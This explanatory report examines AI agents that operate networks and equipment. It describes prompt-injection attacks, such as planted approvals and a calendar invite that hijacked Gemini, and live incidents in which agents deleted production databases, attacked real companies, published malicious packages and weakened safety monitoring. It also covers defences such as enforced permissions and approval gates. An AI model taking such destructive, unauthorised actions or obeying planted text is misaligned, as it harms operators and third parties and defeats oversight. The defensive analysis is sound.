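Unlike the earlier cases, prompt injection is a deliberate attack. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form. A prompt might contain an operator's request, a customer's ticket and a page of logs, all as text. The model has to work out which parts are instructions, and it can get this wrong.

An agent for networks or equipment reads a lot of text that outsiders can influence. Customers write tickets, and a log may contain text from a machine that an intruder controls. Colleagues edit wiki pages and written procedures, often without review. Even device names are text that somebody chose, and the agent reads them whenever it lists the devices on a network.

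Bilal and colleagues consider the main security risk to be a "confused deputy", a program with real authority that can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. As Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* explains, an attacker doesn't need to break into the network controller if the agent already has legitimate access to it. The attacker doesn't have to plant an explicit instruction either, because false entries in past incident reports can lead an agent to the wrong diagnosis, and false measurements can lead it to the wrong remedy. To an observer, the result may look like an ordinary repair that went badly.

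*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted instructions succeed against agents for network operations. Each agent received a legitimate task, such as investigating packet loss, and a ticket, alert, log, procedure or chat message. In 80 of the 130 scenarios, this text contained a planted instruction. The agent then chose one of six tools, whose functions ranged from reading measurements to changing a configuration. The tools were mock-ups, so no real network was affected. The table gives the percentage of attacks that led to an unsafe action.

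| Model | No defence | Safety warning in the prompt | Warning, with outside text marked as untrusted | Second opinion from the same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 63.8% | 48.8% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| All three | 82.5% | 25.6% | 18.3% | 10.0% |

Warnings helped a great deal, but their effect varied by model. The warning that nearly solved the problem for Llama let almost two thirds of the attacks through for Qwen. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that the old prompt still protects the network.

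Without a defence, text that simply told the agent to ignore policy succeeded in 67.5% of cases, while text that falsely claimed a manager's approval, an emergency or a vendor's instruction succeeded in 97.5%. Taukoor and colleagues found something similar when Mistral 7B translated operators' requests into controller changes. Ten requests claimed approval without evidence, and the model proposed a change for all ten, even when its prompt told it to refuse unsafe commands.

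The light-curtain proof shows why a better warning cannot fully solve this problem. "The change manager has approved this" reads the same whether or not it is true, so no judge that sees only the message can always be right. The agent, or something that checks its commands, has to look up the approval somewhere the attacker cannot write to. When Shayoni and colleagues added a program that looked up approvals this way, none of the 240 attacks succeeded.

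Their percentages don't measure the risk for current products, because all three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and each agent chose only one action. A larger model may be better at recognising a planted instruction, but an agent that works through dozens of steps reads far more text, which gives an attacker more chances to plant one.

Large commercial assistants have also been vulnerable, including one that could operate real equipment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an email or calendar invitation could hijack assistants powered by Google's Gemini. The attacker needed no access to the victim's account or home. When the user later asked about their emails or appointments, the assistant read the planted text. In the demonstrations, it then opened windows and turned on a boiler in the home.

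The researchers used only their own accounts and homes. They rated the boiler as a moderate safety problem and the window as a severe one, because an open window could let in a burglar. Both devices are less dangerous than a chemical reactor, but the assistant had the same basic weakness as an industrial agent that reads tickets and writes setpoints. It could read text from strangers and operate equipment, with too few safeguards between the two.

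Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published them that August. By then Google had added several defences, including software that looks for planted instructions and more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. The demonstration does not show that these particular attacks still work. Nassi and colleagues estimated that defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

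Industrial plants have more unusual and poorly documented equipment than homes, but this is weak protection. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that when the consultancy Booz Allen directed models to attack an isolated laboratory, they met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment they had not seen before. Results vary widely between models. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in a separate test, where models only planned such attacks, three of ten succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts and others in far fewer.

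## Failures reported from live systems

Most of the mistakes described so far happened in simulators, testbeds or researchers' own homes. The best-documented agent failures on live systems come from cloud computing, where some engineers already let agents change the systems their customers use. These failures affected a cost-tracking tool, a booking database and other companies' computers, not valves or routers, but an agent managing a network or a building would have similar access and could misuse it in similar ways.

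### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on its cloud services. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported the cause the following February, citing four Amazon employees. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the live system. Reuters relayed the newspaper's account that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service runs, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

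Amazon confirmed the interruption in a public statement but blamed user error. It traced the problem to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an engineer or program can use) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The problem affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) places the region in mainland China. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon called that report entirely false.

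The two accounts of the December event conflict less than the headlines suggest. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the agent's involvement "coincidental", according to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026). Excessive permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it would choose to. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineer had too much access and the agent also picked a drastic repair.

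Amazon told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Someone may therefore have approved the deletion or turned the requests off, but Amazon did not say which. This affects blame, because an engineer who approved a clearly described deletion made a different mistake from one who did not know it was about to happen.

Amazon also did not describe how it restored the service. If Kiro was rebuilding the environment from scratch, that may account for much of the 13 hours. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This fits its diagnosis of an access problem, but it would also help guard against an agent's bad choices.

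### A deleted booking database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which those businesses relied on. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found login credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

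The agent needed an access token to do this, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the production data in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

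The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the company got its data back two days after the deletion.

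Railway confirmed the deletion, but its account differs from Crane's on two points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for the company:

| | Crane | Railway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access tokens | Every token gives full control | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Backups | They sat on the same volume and disappeared with it | Railway also keeps offsite copies, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |

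All the data was recovered, which supports Railway's position on the backups. But Crane had no way of knowing about these copies, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make it obvious which kind of token to choose.

Railway also had some warning. Its web dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same API call. A Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window did not apply. There is no sign that an agent was involved. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS deletion.

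When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. It is fairly weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The events are consistent with a guess, though. Crane's stronger point is that the agent had been given written instructions against destructive actions and made the deletion anyway.

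Other reports describe similar losses, though these cases are much less well documented. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a blog post from a company that sells database tools, mentions an agent that wiped a database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed, and another that deleted a database along with its snapshots. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server.

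### Test agents that attacked real companies

An agent can also do harm on a live system while treating it as a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

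| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the main public repository for Python programs, and used a stolen login to enter a security company's live database | Repeatedly called the internet a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
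| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated companies' systems | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in the same depth |

Fifteen outside machines installed the Mythos 5 package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them, which limited the damage. One of these machines leaked the login that Mythos 5 then used. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic notified the affected parties, but its assessment does not cover how they recovered.

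Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It changed its view after testing how Mythos 5 responded to evidence. Fresh copies of the model, shown each result from the incident on its own, judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

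Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned the original upload route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

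A reminder to stay within the task's scope worked well, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. This is worrying for long maintenance jobs, in which an agent may take dozens of steps after reading its limits. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation.

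As at Amazon, the agent's access and its behaviour both contributed. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* also treats containment as the main lesson. But isolation can fail without anyone noticing, and the models had many chances to detect the failure. Engineers who test an agent on a digital twin could face the same problem if the twin still had a working connection to the plant.

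These incidents may not be good evidence about ordinary use, because Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something. In a simulated version of the problem, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents independently.

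Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

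### The outages of November 2026

A series of large outages in the United States in November 2026 led to fears that AI agents were failing on a much larger scale. So far there is no good evidence that an agent acting alone caused any of them. The stated causes vary a lot, as reported in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026), and Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026).

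| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights stopped nationwide for about four hours | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data and overwhelmed older equipment |
| Microsoft | Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services | A months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
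| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network | Maintenance |
| Apple | Several online services | An internal update |

Officials did link some of the outages to AI, but less directly. AI models now find security flaws much faster than people used to, and attackers have similar models, so organisations hurry to install patches (software changes that fix the flaws). A poorly tested patch can break a working system. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

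Stanciuc also relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately gave members of Congress this explanation. Others have since said much the same on the record. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed patching for its recent problems. The bank had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

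Patching is a plausible cause of some of the outages but probably not all. The FAA was replacing cables, and Microsoft's bug was months old. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything yet.

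It is also unclear how unusual the period was. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But Walker notes that the previous 30 days had only three major outages, when five would be typical.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. A bank that installs a faulty patch for an AI-found flaw has an AI-related problem, but a different one from a bank whose agent deletes a database. In the patching explanation, the trouble comes from how quickly an organisation changes its systems after AI finds a flaw. Limiting an agent's write access would not have helped if no agent made the change.

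### Why few reports do not show a low failure rate

Some of these cases are much better established than others. Railway and PocketOS agree that an agent deleted the database, and Anthropic disclosed the incidents involving its own models. Amazon confirms the Cost Explorer interruption but denies that AI was the cause. The lost television season and the deletions that Madden lists remain unconfirmed. None of the confirmed cases here involved an agent damaging a live network, building or industrial plant.

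It would be a mistake to conclude from this that agents rarely fail. The number of public reports depends on three things:

reports = changes made by agents × failure rate × share of failures that become public

Public reports can't show how often agents' changes to live systems fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many changes agents make or what share of the failures stays private. For example, if there were three public reports, agents had made 10,000 changes, and every failure had become public, the failure rate would be 0.03%. If only 1% of failures had become public, there would have been 300 failures and the rate would be 3%. If agents had made 10 million changes and 1% of failures had become public, the rate would be 0.003%.

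A record without failures is also weak evidence of safety unless it is long. If each change fails independently with probability p, the chance that n changes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. An operator whose agent has made 300 changes without a failure therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. Operators seem to have given few agents control of physical equipment, so there may have been few chances for an accident.

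Anthropic's incidents show that an average failure rate can mislead even when the number of runs is known. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the situation that had led to Mythos 5's incident, the model took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. Most of the 141,006 runs presumably never put a model in such a situation. An agent that handles thousands of routine changes well could similarly fail most of the time in a rare emergency.

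Disclosure is selective as well. The public learned about Kiro's role because Amazon employees spoke to a newspaper two months after an interruption that had prompted no customer inquiries. Crane went public while PocketOS was in crisis and Railway had no answer. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed that one of its test agents had reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as McKerchar recounts. A utility or factory may have stronger reasons to keep failures quiet, such as security, liability or the risk of alarming the public.

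Companies may also miss failures in their own records. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January 2026 incident with Opus 4.6, which was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious. Few building or plant operators are likely to keep records this detailed, and without them an agent's mistake can look like an ordinary equipment fault.

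Incident databases have these gaps too, along with some of their own. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, an entry in the organisation's public monitor of AI incidents, attributes at least two outages to unauthorised changes by Kiro. Amazon denies the second outage and blames the first on permissions. The entry labels its summary and reasoning as AI-generated. A researcher who only counted entries would treat this disputed account as settled. Databases can also miss AI incidents that companies record as user error.

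Publicity can also exaggerate the danger, because a deleted database attracts attention that thousands of successful changes don't. These cases therefore don't show that agents fail more often than people either. LeadDev reports that Amazon maintains its AI tools are no more prone to mistakes than people. To test this, outsiders would need to know how many comparable changes the tools and people had each made, and how many had gone wrong.

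More incidents seem likely. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares putting agents on call to fix faults with automating a control system, and considers agents perhaps the most complex software people have built. This is only a forecast, but it could prove right even if agents become more reliable. If the failure rate per change fell by half while agents made ten times as many changes, there would be five times as many failures.

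## Limiting what an agent may change

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been given written instructions against destructive actions, but it had found a token that permitted them. Railway's servers would accept any request the token permitted, so the instructions could only affect what the model was likely to try.

A model usually follows the instructions in its prompt, but not always. A permission is a rule that another program enforces when the agent's command arrives, regardless of what the model has read or concluded. Suppose an agent with a good prompt still attempts a forbidden change in 1 task out of 1,000. Over 20,000 tasks, it will make about 20 attempts, and an enforced rule that covers the change will block all of them. Bilal and colleagues therefore want operators to put the division between low-risk and high-risk actions in an enforced policy rather than in the prompt.

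### The confused deputy

An agent with valid permissions can still use them on behalf of someone who lacks them, a problem known as the confused deputy. Suppose a contractor who cannot log in to a company's firewall writes in a support ticket that a repair requires opening the firewall to an outside address. An agent that handles tickets and can configure the firewall makes the change. The firewall can check only the agent's login, which is valid, so it accepts the command without detecting that the request came from the contractor.

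Prompt injection can cause an agent to misuse its authority, a failure known as the "confused deputy" problem, but so can an honest mistake in a ticket. As a defence, Bilal and colleagues propose letting the model draft changes while a separate gate, which the model cannot bypass, decides whether to apply them. Help Net Security points out that without this split, the security of the whole system depends on its most unpredictable component.

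Narrow permissions limit the damage a confused agent can do. If the agent cannot change the firewall, a contractor gains nothing by persuading it to. But the agent can still become confused and misuse whatever authority it has left.

### Seven limits and their gaps

Operators can restrict an agent in several ways at once. The examples below are for an agent that adjusts the temperature on one floor of an office.

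| Limit | Example | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate identity | The agent has its own login and never uses an engineer's | Anything that login permits |
| Short-lived credentials | The login expires after 30 minutes | Misuse within the 30 minutes |
| Device and command list | The agent may write the setpoint of floor 3 and nothing else | A bad setpoint on floor 3 |
| Value range | 20–24 °C | A permitted value that is wrong today |
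| Rate limit | At most 1 °C every 15 minutes | A slow drift |
| Time window | Weekdays from 07:00 to 19:00 | A mistake at 10:00 |
| Network segmentation | The agent's computer can connect only to a gateway that checks commands | A bad command that passes the checks |

An agent should first have its own identity, because most of the other limits depend on it. If the agent shares an engineer's account, the equipment cannot apply stricter rules to the agent, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineer. According to LeadDev, Amazon says that Kiro had broader permissions than engineers expected. Overly broad permissions are easier to miss when an agent inherits them from a person.

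Short-lived credentials would have helped PocketOS. If the token had expired when the work on web domains was finished, an agent that found it later could not have used it. Expiry does little, however, if the agent can renew its own access.

A list of permitted commands can allow much more than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of the active users of the tool's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules permitted any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which allows almost anything. Permission to run scripts on a router would be similarly broad.

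Segmenting the network stops the agent from bypassing the other limits. A gateway that checks every setpoint is no use if the agent can also reach the building controller directly. Industrial plants already divide their networks this way, into what the security standard IEC 62443 calls zones and conduits.

### How a router permits or refuses a change

Many routers accept changes through NETCONF, a protocol that presents the device's configuration as a tree of named settings. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018; RFC 8341) defines the internet standard for restricting access to these settings. It distinguishes five operations: create, read, update, delete and execute.

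When a request arrives, the router goes through the rules for the user's groups in order and applies the first that matches both the operation and the part of the tree. If no rule matches, the usual defaults permit reading and most commands that do not write settings, but refuse writing. The router first checks whether the user may run the command, then whether the user may change each setting the command would alter.

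One of the standard's examples lets a group read and update a single network interface but not create or delete it. Suppose an operator gives an agent that permission for "branch-3", the connection to a branch office. An earlier rule denies the agent all access to the rules themselves.

| Request | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the settings of branch-4 | Permitted | No rule matches, and the default permits reading |
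| Update branch-3's description | Permitted | The branch-3 rule allows updates |
| Delete branch-3 | Refused | The rule does not cover deletion |
| Update branch-4 | Refused | No rule matches, and the default refuses writing |
| Add a rule granting itself more access | Refused | The earlier rule blocks it |
| Change branch-3 from enabled to disabled | Permitted | This is also an update |

The last request would cut off the branch office. A rule for an interface covers every setting beneath it, so a more careful operator would name only the settings the agent needs. Even then, the agent could give those settings bad values. The rule has no field for a value range, a rate or a time of day, so another program has to enforce those limits.

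The order of the rules also matters, because the router never reaches denials placed below a rule that permits everything. An agent that belongs to the engineers' group as well as its own may gain the engineers' rights.

A permitted edit can affect settings the agent has no right to change. Some settings are alternatives, so creating one automatically removes the other, and the standard requires no permission for the removal. Bierman and Bjorklund warn administrators about this. The standard also has routers count refused writes, which gives operators an easy way to notice that an agent is attempting changes outside its job or that its access rules are wrong.

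Cui and colleagues propose using this standard for language-model agents, with each agent registered as a separate user. This seems sensible because the mechanism predates the agents and works the same way however persuasive a model's reasoning is.

### Checking the agent's tool calls

A tool-level policy can check the values in a command before it reaches a device. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its inputs. For the office floor, a rule could allow the setpoint tool only when the floor is 3 and the value is between 20 and 24. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

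Writing such rules for every task would be a lot of work, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers information. The danger is that planted text might cause the model to widen the agent's permissions.

Progent compares each new policy with the one it would replace. If the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, so the result does not depend on a model's judgment.

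Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks such as banking and email in which attackers plant instructions. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Progent automatically approved every request for wider permissions to simulate a careless user. The initial policies alone cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from blocking tools the task did not need.

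Office tasks differ from operating pumps and routers. Progent also cannot stop a harmful call that falls within what the task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside review of such defences, adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

### One floor, 20 to 24 °C

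Suppose an agent may move floor 3's setpoint between 20 and 24 °C, by at most 1 °C every 15 minutes. A gateway between the agent and the building controller enforces this. Let s be the current setpoint, u the requested one, and m the total distance the agent has moved the setpoint in the past 15 minutes. The gateway accepts a request for floor 3 only if

20 ≤ u ≤ 24 and m + |u − s| ≤ 1

The setpoint starts at 21 °C.

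| Time | Request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | 22 °C | Accepted |
| 09:05 | 23 °C | Refused, because the setpoint has already moved 1 °C |
| 09:16 | 23 °C | Accepted |
| 09:20 | 72 °C, from a manual that uses Fahrenheit | Refused, outside the range |
| 09:32 | 24 °C | Accepted |
| 09:48 | 25 °C | Refused, outside the range |

The gateway has to track earlier changes. If it checked only the size of each step, the agent could make four 1 °C changes in a minute. If it started a new count every quarter hour, the agent could make one change at 09:14 and another at 09:15. The gateway should also read s from the controller and keep its own record of m, because the agent's account of what it has done may be wrong.

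Progent's rules check only the current call, so they cannot express this rate limit on their own. Revising the permitted range after each change would be one workaround, but it would need approval every time, because Progent would treat a range with new values as an expansion. For example, when the setpoint rises from 21 to 22 °C, the permitted range would move from 20–22 °C to 21–23 °C, which adds values above 22 °C.

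These limits stop gross errors and give people time to notice smaller ones. They still allow quite a lot of harm:

- **Drift.** The agent can move the floor from 20 to 24 °C in about 45 minutes, one permitted step at a time.
- **Swings.** It can go up and down by 1 °C all day, for a total of 96 °C of movement, wasting energy and wearing out equipment.
- **Failed equipment.** A setpoint of 21 °C is within the limits even if the heating has broken down and the room is at 12 °C.
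- **Combined effects.** If 30 floors have similar agents, all of them can ask for more cooling on the hottest afternoon of the year and overload the building's electricity supply.

The limits can also block a good change. If somebody sets the floor to 26 °C by hand, the agent cannot lower it back into the range, because 25 °C is still outside the range and going straight to 24 °C is too large a step. The gateway needs an exception for moves towards the range, or a way to call a person.

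A daily cap of 4 °C on total temperature changes would stop the swings, and a cap on how many floors may increase cooling at once would protect the electricity supply. Enforcing the second cap requires a program that monitors every floor. Each additional limit will block some useful changes, so operators have to decide which harms are worth preventing this way.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

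*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies the combined effects of agents' actions in office work. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so only somebody who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

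Limiting each command an agent can give may not prevent an outage. Suppose an agent may take any one link out of service for repair, and a site has two links. The agent takes down the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The two commands look alike, but the second disconnects the site if the first link is still down.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each action and traces where every file came from. It classifies the next action as allowed, a violation or unknown, so an action with missing evidence is not treated as safe. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Letting it block actions reduced the share of cases in which one agent carried out an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%. A version for infrastructure would have to trace the state of equipment instead of the origin of files, which is probably harder because people and other programs also change that state.

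### More authority, more evidence

Permissions settle what an agent can do, but not when it has good enough reason to do it. Bilal and colleagues address this with an assurance contract, which attaches obligations to each rung of their autonomy ladder:

C = (T, R, G, U, B)

Each rung is defined by its tools (T) and gates (G). R is the evidence the agent must collect. U covers staged rollout, rollback and audit records, and B sets budgets for tool calls, time and risk. Higher rungs permit more powerful tools, so the gates and other obligations become stricter.

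| Rung | Evidence required | Rollout and records | Budgets and success criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | A source for each observation | Record of the evidence | Few tool calls, few false citations |
| Analyst | Several hypotheses, with checks for contradictions | Report that includes discarded hypotheses | Limited time to reach a diagnosis |
| Planner-executor | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate, evidence for rollback | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation period | No broken rules in the checks, limited time and risk |
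| Closed loop | Continuous monitoring, a defined trigger, evidence of recovery | Signed log, rollback record, scheduled audits | Limited frequency of action, few regressions |

An agent meets its contract only if the record of its work satisfies every part. A planner-executor that finds the right repair but has no evidence for a rollback must stop and call a person. It must also stop if its budget runs out, a gate blocks the change, or its observations keep contradicting one another.

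Bilal and colleagues also suggest a risk score for deciding whether the agent may proceed:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

A change's risk score can be a weighted sum of its blast radius (the estimated amount it could affect), its novelty (how far it differs from changes known to be safe), and the share of it that tests don't cover. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, all three weights are 1, and the agent may act alone up to a score of 1. Editing one router's description might score 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the agent could do it alone. Setting a new routing preference on 40 routers, with tests that cover 30% of the change, might score 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.1, so it would go to an engineer.

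A familiar, fully tested change to every router in the company has a sum of exactly 1 and passes, even though an unforeseen fault would be disastrous. A separate cap on the number of routers a change may affect would be safer.

The contract is a useful checklist, but Bilal and colleagues describe it as a template and do not claim that anyone has implemented or tested all of it on every rung. Operators also need to calibrate its thresholds against real changes, and they may have little data on the rare, severe failures that matter most.

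### Should a person approve every change?

Cui and colleagues propose that an operator approve each configuration before deployment. Software first checks the configuration's syntax and the agent's permissions. The operator then sees the proposed change, the reasons for it and a confidence score, and can approve, modify, reject or defer it. Their main argument is that operators know things that may be missing from the data, such as planned maintenance, promises to particular customers and how much risk the company accepts. Their document is a draft for discussion, not a standard. Its firmest requirement is that people keep the final say over high-impact changes.

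Others would let an agent make routine changes without approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether somebody can undo them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for a similar approach, in which only high-impact or uncertain actions go to reviewers.

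One reason to limit what an agent may change is that people may not have time to review every request. Suppose 40 floors each request a setpoint change every 15 minutes, for a total of 160 requests an hour. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who received a full log of the agent's work took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision. At that speed, one person would need about 103 minutes to review an hour's requests.

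The other reason is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests begin to approve them without much thought. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 problem reports about agents and files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

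### How well people review

Anthropic tested approvals by having 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with its agent and, partway through, replacing one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, itself an AI system, blocked 89% of the same commands.

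These figures probably exaggerate how careless an engineer would be with a live network. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was promoting the feature that uses the classifier. A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands cannot replace a fixed limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

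Better information seems to help people judge requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers, each using one of four displays, to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
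| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The summary did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so its benefit is uncertain. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The reviewers were volunteers recruited through social media, so trained operators might do better. But unsafe requests would be much rarer in real work, which makes them easier to miss.

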